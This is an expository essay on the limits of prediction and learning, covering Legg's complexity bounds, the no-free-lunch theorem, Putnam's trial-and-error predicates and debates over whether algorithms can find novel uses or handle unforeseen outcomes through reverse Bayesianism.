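Legg used the opposite sequence to work out how complex a powerful predictor must be. He measured a sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and measured predictors in the same way. A program for the opposite sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and instructions for flipping its answers, so it is at most *c* bits longer than the predictor, where *c* is the same for all predictors.

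So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have complexity greater than *n* − *c*. If it were any simpler, its opposite sequence would be one of the sequences it has to learn. For example, if *c* were 100, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 would have to be more than 9,900 bits long.

The bound applies only to predictors that learn *all* sequences up to some complexity. A very simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million patternless bits and every later bit is 0, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits.

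Legg also showed that predictors not much longer than the bound exist. His predictor has built into it the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits until that many have printed enough bits, then copies one that agrees with the data. No algorithm can compute this number for every *n*, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but gives no general way to build it. Legg also proved that, for any consistent formal system able to express the claim, there is a limit on *n* beyond which the system cannot be used to prove that any particular predictor has this ability. For reasonable choices of system, he put the limit at around 1,000.

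Legg also showed that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, always prints the *n*th bit within 2^*n* steps. This includes any sequence that we could realistically compute. The predictor works by running every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps. After 50 bits, each guess requires about 5 × 10^30 steps, or 160,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second. A predictor fast enough to use in practice fails on its opposite sequence, which we could also realistically compute because it takes about as long to compute as the predictor's guesses.

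### Adding random choice

If the predictor tosses a coin, its guess can't be computed in advance, but the environment only needs the probability of each guess. Suppose an algorithm can compute these probabilities and they are rational numbers, so that it can compare them exactly with one half. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor guesses 1 next, given the bits so far. The environment outputs 1 if *p* is at most one half, and 0 otherwise.

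The predictor is then correct with probability at most one half at every step, so over *n* steps

expected number of mistakes ≥ *n*/2.

For example, a predictor might guess 1 with probability (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2), where *k* is the number of 1s among the *m* bits so far. If the environment again produces 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the probabilities of a mistake are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and 1/2. That gives about 2.8 expected mistakes in five steps, compared with the majority predictor's five. Tossing a fair coin every time would average 2.5 mistakes, so random choice at best halves the loss, and a coin toss does this without any learning.

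The proof assumes rational probabilities only for convenience. An algorithm can compute other probabilities to any desired precision, but it may never be able to determine whether one is exactly one half. If the environment computes the probability at step *t* to within 2^(−*t*) and outputs the bit that is less likely by that estimate, the small errors add up to less than one mistake in total, however long the sequence is.

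A randomised predictor can do better than its average on a lucky run. Suppose it tosses a coin once at the start, then always guesses 1 if the coin lands heads and always guesses 0 if it lands tails. Here *p* is always one half, so the environment outputs only 1s, and the predictor has an even chance of being right at every step or wrong at every step. No randomised predictor can have a better than even chance of eventually reaching a point after which it makes no more errors. If one did, then from some step onwards it would be correct with probability above one half, which the construction rules out.

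This also limits what we can expect evolution to learn. In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) hypothesised that no efficient learning algorithm is universal, but that evolutionary change could learn to achieve any set of goals, given an enormous amount of time. Raj was thinking of goals that an agent can physically reach, and for these a long enough blind search may well succeed. In the prediction task, extra time does not help. A program that mutates its own rules at random and keeps the ones that work is a randomised predictor. If an algorithm can compute that program's probabilities, there is a sequence on which the program's expected error rate is at least one half.

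### The no-free-lunch theorem

People often cite a different result, the no-free-lunch theorem, to support the claim that no learner is universal. For bit sequences, the theorem is that every predictor makes exactly *n*/2 mistakes on average over all 2^*n* sequences of length *n*, weighted equally.

Of the sequences that begin with any given string, exactly half continue with 0 and half with 1. So whatever the predictor guesses next, at random or not, it is wrong half the time on average. For example, there are eight three-bit sequences, which require 24 guesses in total, and every deterministic predictor gets exactly 12 right. David Wolpert proved a similar theorem in 1996 for programs that learn from labelled examples. Every learning algorithm has the same expected error rate on inputs it has not seen, averaged equally over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

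The theorem does not require the learner to be computable, so in that respect it is more general than Putnam's argument. But it is a weaker reason for pessimism because it depends on giving every sequence equal weight, which amounts to assuming that each bit is a fair coin toss. Under that assumption, the past contains no information about the future, so learning from it is useless.

The equal weighting also means nearly all the weight goes to sequences with no pattern. There are fewer than 2^900 programs shorter than 900 bits, but there are 2^1000 sequences of 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in 10^30 of these sequences can be produced by a program that short. A learner could do extremely well on every sequence that can without noticeably affecting its average.

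Sterkenburg draws a more modest lesson from such results, that every learning algorithm relies on assumptions that suit only some circumstances. He adds that an exact version of the theorem must specify the learning problem and what counts as success, and that some weak enough standards of success do allow a free lunch.

Anyone who expects the world to contain regularities can reject the no-free-lunch theorem's equal weighting, and the theorem then gives them no reason to doubt that one learner is better than another. They cannot dismiss the opposite sequence on those grounds, because it is regular enough for a program to print. If the predictor is simple, the sequence may be as simple as 1, 0, 1, 0.

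## What a procedure gains by being allowed to change its answer

The construction that defeats every predictor works because a predictor can't change a prediction once it has made it. Under a more forgiving standard, a procedure working on a single question can change its answer any finite number of times, and it succeeds if it eventually reaches the right answer and keeps it. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold both described such procedures in 1965, in the same issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Putnam called the idea trial and error, and Gold called it limiting recursion.

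### Deciding whether a program stops

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. No algorithm does this correctly in every case. If one did, we could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The algorithm would be wrong about this program whether it predicted that the program would stop or run forever.

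A procedure that may change its answer can solve the problem. *Early Hypercomputers*, a survey of machines meant to outdo ordinary computers, quotes a simple version by the computer scientist Peter Kugel. The procedure first outputs "no, it will not stop" and then simulates the program. If the simulation stops, the procedure changes its answer to "yes", so for a program that stops after a trillion steps, the answer is wrong until then. If the program never stops, the original "no" is correct. The last answer is therefore correct in every case, and the procedure changes its answer at most once.

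The program that does the opposite of the procedure's answer no longer makes the procedure wrong. It runs the procedure on itself, gets the answer "no", and stops, so the procedure switches to "yes", which is correct. To do the opposite of the *last* answer, the program would have to determine which answer was the last, and it cannot.

For example, one program might search for a cube that is the sum of two positive cubes, and another for a fifth power that is the sum of four positive fifth powers. The procedure starts with "no" for both. The first search never ends, because there is no such cube. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there was no such fifth power either, but there is one, and it took almost two centuries to find: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Until the second search gets to 144, the procedure's output is "no" for both programs, and nothing in it shows which answer is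 wrong.

### Which questions revision can settle

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, worked out exactly which questions such procedures can answer. He described a procedure by a computable function *f*(*x*, *y*), which gives its answer to question *x* at step *y*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A set *A* is limit-computable, or in Putnam's terms a "trial and error predicate", if some such function satisfies, for every *x*,

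*x* ∈ *A* ⇔ lim *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 as *y* → ∞

*x* ∉ *A* ⇔ lim *f*(*x*, *y*) = 0 as *y* → ∞.

The limit here is simply the value that *f* takes at every step from some point on.

Putnam proved that these are exactly the sets that logicians call Δ⁰₂ ("delta-zero-two"). A set is Δ⁰₂ if there are two computable tests, *R* and *S*, such that

*x* ∈ *A* ⇔ there is an *a* such that *R*(*x*, *a*, *b*) holds for every *b*

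*x* ∉ *A* ⇔ there is an *a* such that *S*(*x*, *a*, *b*) holds for every *b*.

If *A* is limit-computable, such tests are easy to find. We let *a* be a step by which the answer has settled and let *b* range over the later steps. *R* checks that the answer at step *b* is still 1, and *S* checks that it is still 0.

We can turn the tests into a procedure by listing the possible reasons for each answer: "yes, because of 0", "no, because of 0", "yes, because of 1", and so on. At each step the procedure checks these reasons against more values of *b*, crosses off any that fail, and outputs the answer that goes with the earliest one left. Every reason for the wrong answer eventually fails, and at least one reason for the right answer never does. Only finitely many reasons come before the first one that never fails, so the procedure eventually settles on the right answer. Putnam recommended much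 the same rule to scientists in his argument against Carnap.

Putnam's other theorem concerns procedures that change their answer at most *k* times, where *k* is the same for every input. A question is confirmable if some algorithm stops whenever the answer is yes and runs forever whenever it is no. Whether a program stops is confirmable, because an algorithm can run the program and stop if it does. Putnam proved that a question has such a procedure for some *k* exactly when we can build it from finitely many confirmable questions with "and", "or" and "not". The symbol for this class is Σ₁*. In an earlier version, *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's* (1961), he noted that computable questions need no changes and confirmable ones need at most one.

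A procedure needs at most two changes, for instance, to reach the right answer on whether exactly one of two programs stops. It starts with "no", switches to "yes" when either program stops, and goes back to "no" if the other one stops too. *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* (Goldfarb, 2025) uses a two-change example to explain the theorem in the other direction. If at least one change occurs, or at least two, we can confirm it by waiting. The starting answer and the number of changes determine the last answer.

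No fixed number of changes is enough for every limit-computable question. Take the question of whether an even number of the programs on a list stop. A procedure can start with "yes", since zero is even, and change its answer each time another program stops, so a longer list may need more changes. To make a procedure limited to *k* changes fail, we write a list of *k* + 1 programs, each of which runs a copy of the procedure on that same list. Whenever the procedure's current answer is correct, the next program stops, which makes the answer wrong. The procedure would need *k* + 1 changes to reach the right answer.

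Some questions remain unanswerable even with no limit on how many times a procedure can change its answer. One is whether a program prints digits forever, which the delivery robot needed to know to follow the list of programs. Suppose a procedure eventually settled on the right answer for every program. We could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, prints another digit at each step while the procedure's answer is "it will not print forever", and pauses while the answer is "it will". Whichever answer the procedure settled on would be wrong. The halting problem is easier because a program can stop only once, but it can pause and resume printing endlessly.

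### What the procedure gives up

The drawback of revision is that we may not know when the answer has settled. Even after the procedure has reached the correct answer, Putnam wrote, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". Some answers are known to be final, such as a "yes" to the halting problem, or any answer given after the procedure has used up a fixed number of permitted changes. But there can be no general way to tell. If an algorithm could calculate, for each program, a step by which Kugel's procedure had settled, we could run the procedure to that step, read off the answer, and solve the halting problem outright.

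*Discrete Transfinite Computation* (2014) identifies this uncertainty as what takes us from computable sets to non-computable ones. It also discusses idealised machines that keep running after infinitely many steps. Every answer has settled by then, but no real agent can wait that long.

How much this matters to an agent depends on whether it faces the same question repeatedly. Suppose the delivery robot must bet every morning on whether the same program will ever stop, and always bets on the procedure's current answer. It will lose only finitely many bets, although it may be unable to calculate how many.

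Now suppose instead that the robot should take lift B on day *n* if the *n*th program ever stops, and lift A if it doesn't. It faces each question on only one morning and has to act on the answer it has by then. It could record which lift it should have taken and correct old entries as more programs stop. Every entry would eventually be right, but correcting an entry wouldn't change the journey the robot had already made. Any algorithm for choosing the lifts must be wrong on infinitely many days, because if it were wrong on only finitely many, we could correct those days with a finite table and would have an algorithm for the halting problem. Many novel situations resemble this second task, since an agent may meet each of them only once and have limited time to respond.

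Putnam's *f* is a fixed computable function, so the procedure involves no chance and gives the same series of answers whenever it gets the same question. An ordinary computer can run it, so it is still an algorithm. It gives up only the requirement to finish with an answer that we can recognise as final. Putnam's theorem therefore supports the view that agents need to be able to revise their conclusions, but not the view that they need to make random choices.

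The theorem also has less to do with learning than the phrase "trial and error" suggests. *Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) gives everyday problem-solving and evolution as examples of trial-and-error behaviour, and proposes that both are more general than Putnam's machines because they are interactive. People and evolving populations try things out and the world affects what happens next, while the halting procedure only computes for longer, without taking actions or receiving rewards. Revision also doesn't make a universal learner possible, since Gold's theorem holds even for a learner that can change its answer as often as it likes.

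### Kugel's proposal and McCarthy's objection

Kugel thought that intelligence might work by computing in the limit. According to *Early Hypercomputers*, he divided the mind into an input processor that classifies what a person perceives, a central processor that works out what to do, an output processor that turns the result into action, and a program selector that decides which mental program to run. A zoologist studying zebras might see an animal, classify it as a tiger, decide to run, and send the right signals to her muscles. Meanwhile, her program selector would halt the zebra-studying program.

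Kugel assigned each part a different kind of uncomputable task. The central processor, for example, would revise its answer a bounded number of times. He also compared how people form theories to a trial-and-error procedure. If every swan we have seen is white, we conclude that all swans are white, and we change our minds when we see a black one.

The swan example shows that people revise their theories, but not that they do anything uncomputable. A short program could store the theory that all swans are white and delete it when given a report of a black one. An ordinary algorithm could produce any finite record of answers, including every answer that people have ever given, so no amount of observed behaviour could establish that minds answer uncomputable questions in the limit.

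Kugel's program selector is supposed to filter out programs that don't finish on every input, but no trial-and-error procedure can do this reliably. If one could, it could also determine whether a program prints digits forever, which no such procedure can do. It would only have to check a second program that takes a number *n* and waits for the first program's *n*th digit, because the second program finishes on every input exactly when the first prints forever. A mind that worked only by trial and error in Putnam's sense therefore could not contain Kugel's selector.

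*Early Hypercomputers* concludes that accepting Kugel's model means rejecting the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can carry out every effective procedure. The halting procedure, at least, does not contradict the thesis, because a Turing machine can carry out each of its steps, and we only read its output differently. In *You Don't Need a Hypercomputer to Evaluate an Uncomputable Function*, Kugel also held that computers, like minds, can evaluate uncomputable functions in ways that go beyond computing.

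John McCarthy recommended that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* reject a paper by Kugel. In his referee report, *Report on Goedel's theorem and cognitive science* (1989), he called the distinction between computable and computable in the limit neither novel nor very significant, and worth at most a footnote. He added that, given reasonable axioms for arithmetic, it would be easy to devise a sentence that Kugel's procedure would eventually reject, but not within the billion steps Kugel had mentioned. He also doubted that Turing would have accepted the thesis about thinking that Kugel attributed to him. Turing had studied what happens when we keep adding to a theory the claim that it is consistent, and McCarthy thought this work went beyond Kugel's notion of thinking.

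McCarthy was right that the idea was not new. Putnam and Gold had published 24 years earlier, and Goldfarb credits the Δ⁰₂ result to another logician, Joseph Shoenfield. McCarthy's point about the billion steps is also good, because an agent may have to act before the procedure corrects its answer.

Putnam used this distinction to show that every consistent formula of basic logic without an equals sign is true under some interpretation whose predicates can be decided with a bounded number of revisions. He had shown in 1957 that an interpretation that makes the formula true cannot always be found if an algorithm must be able to confirm each predicate's yes answers or its no answers. Putnam and a co-author published the corresponding result for logic with an equals sign in 1969, but almost nobody noticed the paper. Goldfarb's 2025 paper gives a readable proof of that result.

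In *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, Schubert applied the distinction to a practical-sounding problem, finding the shortest program that produces a given finite list of outputs from given inputs. No algorithm can do this in general, because a shorter program that is still running may yet produce the right outputs. A procedure that revises its answer can start with a program that stores the list, run all the shorter programs in parallel, and switch whenever one shorter than its current answer works. It eventually reaches a shortest program, since there are only finitely many shorter ones to try. Schubert concluded that such problems, though strictly unsolvable, are still within the reach of mechanical procedures in an important sense.

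One such procedure is not enough for an infinite list, because of Gold's theorem. Schubert suggested imagining a growing community of machines instead. The first machine looks for the shortest program that fits the first item, the second looks for the shortest that fits the first two, and so on. Each machine eventually settles, and from some machine onwards they all settle on the same program, provided they break ties in the same way. However, nobody watching could be sure which machines had settled, or whether a later machine would settle on a different program.

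## The argument that new uses of things cannot be listed in advance

A procedure that revises its answers still needs a question someone can state, such as whether a particular program stops. In many novel situations the difficulty comes earlier, because the agent does not yet have the idea it needs. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and its only tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight, but nothing in its program connects engine blocks with coconuts. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that an organism could find the connection but an algorithm could not.

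They build their argument on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an agent. A step affords climbing, for example. An affordance depends on the agent as well as the object, so what a screwdriver affords varies with who is holding it and what that person is trying to do. The argument has six steps:

1. Every object has an indefinite number of uses. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window.
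2. Nobody can list these uses in advance or deduce one from another. An engine block can be a tractor's chassis, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. The fact that it holds down paper does not imply that it has a corner sharp enough for a coconut.
3. An algorithm reasons deductively from an ontology, which is the set of objects, properties and relations that its designer defined. It can find only the uses that this ontology contains or implies.
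4. So no algorithm can find and exploit a truly new use.
5. Organisms do this all the time. Someone with a leaking ceiling may wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape.
6. So organisms can do things that no algorithm can, and no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues call the uses of a thing "indefinite", meaning that nobody can know them all beforehand, whether or not there are infinitely many. They compare a program to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only in ways their design allows. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can make pieces of any shape and join them anywhere, so there is no longer a fixed list of parts.

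### Listing uses and recognising good ones

A few lines of code can list every use that anyone will ever describe in plain English, by printing every string of letters and spaces in order of length. The claim that nobody can list the uses is therefore false if taken literally. But a computer printing a billion strings per second would take more than 10^21 years to reach the 27-character phrase "crack a coconut on a corner". Nearly all the strings before it would be gibberish, and the hard part is recognising the useful ones.

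Roli and colleagues could fairly object that these strings mean nothing to the program that prints them. The phrase "reset the router" would have been on the list in 1700, when nobody could have understood it. But the robot's motors accept a finite number of different commands, so a program can list sequences of commands instead of descriptions. Anything the robot could do with the engine block in a given time is one of those sequences. The robot could carry out a sequence that cracks the coconut even if its ontology has no concept of sharpness with which to describe it.

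The LEGO comparison has a similar weakness. A program that stores types of brick cannot represent half a brick, but one that stores shapes as coordinates can represent a brick cut at any angle, to whatever precision its memory allows. Its designer has to define space and solid matter but does not have to list the possible pieces in advance.

A more plausible version of the claim is that nobody can list exactly the uses that work. Roli and colleagues give a good reason for this. What an object is good for depends on the agent's goals and on what else is around, and both keep changing, partly because of what the agent does. However, an agent with a coconut needs only one use that works now.

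They are also right that we can't deduce one use of an engine block from another. Both uses may still follow from other facts, such as the block's weight and shape. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that a planning program could discover the coconut use if it had three facts: the block has rigid, sharp corners; breakable things break when hit against such corners; and coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is specific to opening coconuts with engine blocks, and the rule about corners applies equally to a clay pot and a kerbstone.

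### What an algorithm can do without an entry

Roli and colleagues would not count the planner's discovery as new, because the planner's ontology already implied it. Their conclusion therefore depends on what "predefined" means. If it describes only uses the designer wrote down, then algorithms regularly find uses that are not predefined, as the planner does. If it also covers every use the program could arrive at from what it knows and observes, then nothing an algorithm finds counts as new. The conclusion is then true by definition and places no limit on what the robot could do with the engine block.

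A deduction about Socrates starts with fixed premises, but a robot's camera keeps supplying new ones that its program does not imply. Roli and colleagues reply that learning from observations doesn't create new categories. To conclude that all ravens are black, we must already have the concepts "raven" and "black". Similarly, a program that keeps updating its estimate of how well engine blocks hold down paper will never discover that they can crack coconuts. That is true of this particular program, because it only considers holding down paper.

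A different program could discover it. Suppose the room contains six objects, and the robot has eight ways of moving a coconut against an object, such as dropping it or swinging it. The program tries the 48 combinations in turn, checks after each whether the camera shows white flesh, and from then on repeats whichever worked. At one minute per trial, this takes at most 48 minutes. The program contains no entry for engine blocks, corners or hardness.

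The designer of this program did choose the eight movements and the test for success. Roli and colleagues discuss a similar robot, which moves at random and happens to hit the block. They ask how the robot could know that "hard and sharp" will be useful and "move to the left" will not. The robot doesn't need to know this beforehand, because it can detect whether the coconut is open.

Roli and colleagues' argument is much stronger when a solution takes several steps. Suppose the robot must carry out five particular combinations in the right order, and nothing visibly improves until the last. There are 48^5 (about 255 million) possible sequences, and trying them all would take 485 years. Roli and colleagues point out that such a robot cannot tell whether it is getting closer, so it would reach the goal only by blind luck, after an unknown length of time.

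This is a good argument against blind search, but it does not show that an algorithm *cannot* succeed, because blind search sometimes succeeds by luck. An organism that knew nothing about which steps help would need just as long. The crows that Roli and colleagues mention can solve problems requiring several steps, so they must have some information about which steps help, perhaps from evolution, past experience or signs of partial progress. Roli and colleagues attribute the crows' success to "semiosis", or making meaning, but they don't identify any step in it that an algorithm could not carry out.

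Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, criticises a different argument for making the same move from practical to logical impossibility. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith had argued that machines cannot match human intelligence because nobody can model a system as complex as the brain well enough to predict it. Rapaport replies that they show only that current mathematical techniques cannot do this. He adds that a perfect model may be unnecessary, since people are imperfect too. Self-driving cars, for instance, need only have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Both replies also apply to the coconut robot. The 485 years are a practical obstacle, which some knowledge of physics could greatly reduce, and the robot does not need to find the best way to open a coconut.

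### Whether organisms escape the argument

Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, so the limit applies to people as well as algorithms. But people still find new uses, so finding one does not require a list. Unless algorithms need a list for some separate reason that does not apply to people, the first two steps of the argument don't show that organisms have an advantage.

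Kauffman and his coauthors had made a related argument ten years earlier in *The Prospects And Limits Of Algorithms In Simulating Creative Decision Making* (Zia, Kauffman and Niiranen, 2012). They argued that no algorithm can solve the frame problem, which they understood as the problem of listing every feature and relation relevant to a task. They also argued that people solve such problems all the time, which they considered strong evidence that the mind is not algorithmic.

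In *The Algorithmic Mind And What It Means To Solve A Problem*, a reply in the same journal, Hordijk objected that Zia and colleagues change the meaning of "solve" halfway through their argument. They expect algorithms to find the best of all possible solutions, which is what solving a problem of this kind means in computer science, but they expect people only to find one that is good enough, which is the everyday meaning. His example is the shortest round trip through a number of cities. A method that is guaranteed to find it may need about 2^100, or 1.27 × 10^30, steps for 100 cities, but fast algorithms can find reasonably short trips, which is also what people settle for.

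Hordijk added that this does not prove that the mind *is* algorithmic. His objection also applies to the 2022 argument, which requires algorithms to have a complete list of uses but organisms to find only one.

Roli and colleagues also argue that algorithms are different because an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, if only as probabilities, and none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. This overlooks memory. The delivery robot that compares average waits acts on its own history, and a language model's stored numbers result from its training. If "inputs" means everything that has ever happened to the system, then an organism's actions may also depend only on its inputs, its original construction and chance.

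They also treat insight as something algorithms lack, even in mathematics. They describe a riddle from a mathematics department's coffee room, in which the solver has to stop treating numerals as numbers and count the closed loops in their shapes. In a riddle of this type, 8809 would give 6, because each 8 has two loops and the 0 and 9 have one each. Someone who considers only the numbers' values would struggle to find the rule, but a program given pictures of the digits could count loops as easily as it could add. AI systems have also proved new theorems, so mathematical discovery is a poor example of what algorithms can't do.

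Roli and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, finds patterns that nobody specified. They answer that it finds them only among variables that people chose, and while maximising a function that people supplied. This is correct, but organisms start with fixed variables too. Human eyes, for example, did not evolve to respond to infrared light. William Herschel discovered it in 1800 because it raised the reading on a thermometer, which he could see. A robot could likewise detect something outside its categories through its effects on what the robot already measures.

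Another objection is that AI systems often surprise us. Roli and colleagues reply that a surprising chess move still follows from the chess program, even if we could not have predicted it. They are right, but a response can be good or bad whether or not it follows from a program.

They call one objection "quite serious", namely that it may be impossible to tell a real agent from a sophisticated algorithm that imitates one. They answer that their theory explains more about organisms, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the theory, but an imitation that nobody could distinguish from an organism would handle novel situations just as well.

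The best support for Roli and colleagues comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that every formal model of an organism leaves out something the organism can do. We can add any particular missing behaviour to the model, but others will always be missing. Roli and colleagues compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. If Rosen was right, no algorithm will do everything that organisms do. But an algorithm doesn't have to be a complete model of an organism to find a way to open a coconut, and it can extend its own model as it goes.

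In 2022, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman concluded that an algorithm cannot perform all the behaviours of organisms. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) makes a more cautious claim. It calls the self-producing organisation of living things "non-computable", meaning that an algorithmic description cannot fully capture how a living thing produces the conditions for its own existence, not that this organisation is impossible to simulate. The newer claim could be true even if a computer could match an organism's response to every new situation.

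### Jaeger on goals and relevance

Jaeger has put more weight on where an agent's goals come from. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes three differences between organisms and algorithms. Organisms manufacture themselves, so they have a goal of their own, to stay alive. They also have no separation between software and hardware. And they live in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a large world, where information is scarce and ambiguous and most problems are poorly defined. An algorithm operates in a small world made up entirely of well-defined data and instructions. Jaeger argues that it can't switch to another way of seeing a situation, because its model of the world is the only world it has.

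He developed the point about goals in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026). Most people now think of intelligence as solving problems, he said, but someone first has to judge which problems are worth solving. A bacterium makes a simple judgement of this kind when it swims towards sugar and away from toxins. Things can be good or bad for it because it has to work to stay alive. Nothing is good or bad for a computer, so its values have to come from outside.

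Jaeger is right that people supply the goals of current AI systems, at least originally. But evolution also gave the bacterium its preference for sugar, as Jaeger acknowledges. He could reply that evolution, unlike a programmer, is not an agent with purposes, so the bacterium's goals are still its own. Whose goals they are may matter a great deal for what we owe to an organism or a machine, but it matters less for whether either can cope with the unexpected. In the coconut example, the robot already had its goal, and the difficulty was finding a way to achieve it.

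Deciding what is relevant is a more serious problem. A robot's camera records millions of pixels, nearly all of them irrelevant to opening coconuts. When the goal is fixed, a program can partly learn what is relevant by checking which observations predict success. This does not help when the goal is unclear, as with the tenant's request about the secret birthday parcel. The robot then needs a way to decide what the tenant would want. People use what they know about parties, friends and secrets, which they also learned from outside themselves.

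Jaeger also uses the argument about lists against the idea that we could replace a brain with artificial parts, one neuron at a time. To build a substitute for a neuron, an engineer would need a list of everything the neuron contributes, and Jaeger thinks no such list can be complete, because a neuron's contribution depends on its context and history. He thinks the replacement would probably fail at some point, but he does not say it is impossible, and he thinks someone would have to try it to find out.

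Jaeger agreed in an interview that a device with judgement was possible, but said that it would need a radically different design, with hardware that maintains and manufactures itself, and that nobody is close to building one. His objection therefore applies only to current machines. It also leaves open whether the new hardware could run an algorithm, since a program might control a machine that makes its own parts, just as a program controls a factory.

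### Outcomes that nobody had considered

Economists have met the same problem in the theory of choice. In the standard theory, which also comes from Savage, an agent knows every possible outcome of every action, assigns probabilities, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Dosi, Marengo and Fagiolo (2001), in *Learning in Evolutionary Environments*, report Kenneth Arrow's objection that a true innovation cannot have been among the events that everyone was considering before it happened.

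Arrow later asked, "How can you have a theory of the unexpected?" If we understood which novelties would emerge, he wrote, they would not be novelties. He gave the example of biologists, who do not try to predict the specific characteristics of future species. They do know some constraints, because any new species must have a lot in common with existing ones.

Arrow's remark is nearly true by definition, but it has a consequence for agents that use Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating probabilities on new evidence. The rule multiplies each possibility's old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. A possibility the agent never considered has no old probability to multiply, and one with a probability of zero stays at zero, so the rule can never bring a new possibility into consideration. But Arrow was writing about predicting novelties, and an agent may be able to respond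 sensibly to something it could not have predicted.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed a rule for doing so. They define a "state" as a list of the outcomes that each available action would lead to. Two actions and two possible outcomes make four states, and adding a third outcome makes nine. An agent's list of states can also grow when it discovers a new action, or a new link between an action and an outcome it already knew. For instance, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the bowls were breeding mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

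Their example of a new outcome is Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but not discovering a continent. Suppose another captain is planning the same voyage and gives these three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. He then hears that there may be an unknown continent. Karni and Vierø's rule is that the old outcomes keep their probabilities relative to one another. If *s* and *t* are any two of the old possibilities, *p* is the old probability and *q* the new one,

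*q*(*s*) / *q*(*t*) = *p*(*s*) / *p*(*t*).

If the captain gives the continent probability *δ*, he must multiply each of the old probabilities by 1 − *δ*. The table shows the results for two values of *δ*.

| Outcome of sailing west | Before the news | After, if *δ* = 0.2 | After, if *δ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches India | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Turns back | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Sinks | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
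| Finds a continent | not considered | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The probabilities of the first three outcomes stay in the ratio 5:3:2. The rule is called "reverse" Bayesianism because Bayes' rule would undo the change. If the captain later learned that there was no continent, he would divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − *δ* and get back to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

This fixed procedure accepts an outcome missing from its original list, so an algorithm doesn't need a complete list to respond to something new. However, the rule applies only once the agent has noticed the new outcome and can describe it.

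Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the assumption that learning of a new outcome should not change an agent's preference between two options that differ only if one of the old possibilities occurs. This is reasonable when the discovery provides no information about those possibilities. But if the continent lies directly between Europe and India, the captain should think reaching India less likely compared with turning back, and the 5:3 ratio should change. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to let a discovery rule out old possibilities, which would cover a continent that blocks the route completely.

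### What the rule leaves open

The captain's decision may depend on *δ*, which the rule does not determine. Suppose he values reaching India at 100, turning back at −20, sinking at −150 and staying at home at 0. Before the news, the voyage has an expected value of 50 − 6 − 30 = 14, so he should go. Suppose he also values finding a continent at −10, because he expects to find nobody there to trade with. If *δ* is 0.2, the voyage is worth 0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 10 = 9.2, and he should still go. If *δ* is 0.6, it is worth 0.4 × 14 − 0.6 × 10 = −0.4, and he should stay at home.

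Karni and Vierø admit that this may look like a serious limitation, but argue that ordinary Bayesianism has an equivalent one. Bayes' rule specifies how to change probabilities but not which ones to start with. In Savage's theory, we work out an agent's starting probabilities from its preferences, and Karni and Vierø say we can work out the probability of a new outcome in the same way.

They are right about the parallel, but it does not help a captain who has not yet formed any preferences about continents. He needs a further rule, such as setting *δ* to the fraction of earlier voyages that found a continent, which would be 0.05 if one voyage in twenty had found one. An algorithm can easily follow such a rule, but reverse Bayesianism does not show that it is the right one.

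With several actions, the agent has even more to determine, because it has to divide the new probability among several new states. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that it is enough to assume also that the result of one action is statistically independent of the result of any other, as with separate slot machines.

Suppose one drug has always been safe, while a second causes a rash with probability 0.3. Doctors then discover that the first drug can also cause a rash, with probability 0.1. If the two are independent, the probability that both drugs would cause a rash is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the probability that only the first would is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The remaining 0.9 is divided between the two original possibilities in their old ratio of 7:3, which gives 0.63 for neither drug causing a rash and 0.27 for only the second causing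 one. The doctors had to learn the figure of 0.1 separately, because this calculation doesn't provide it.

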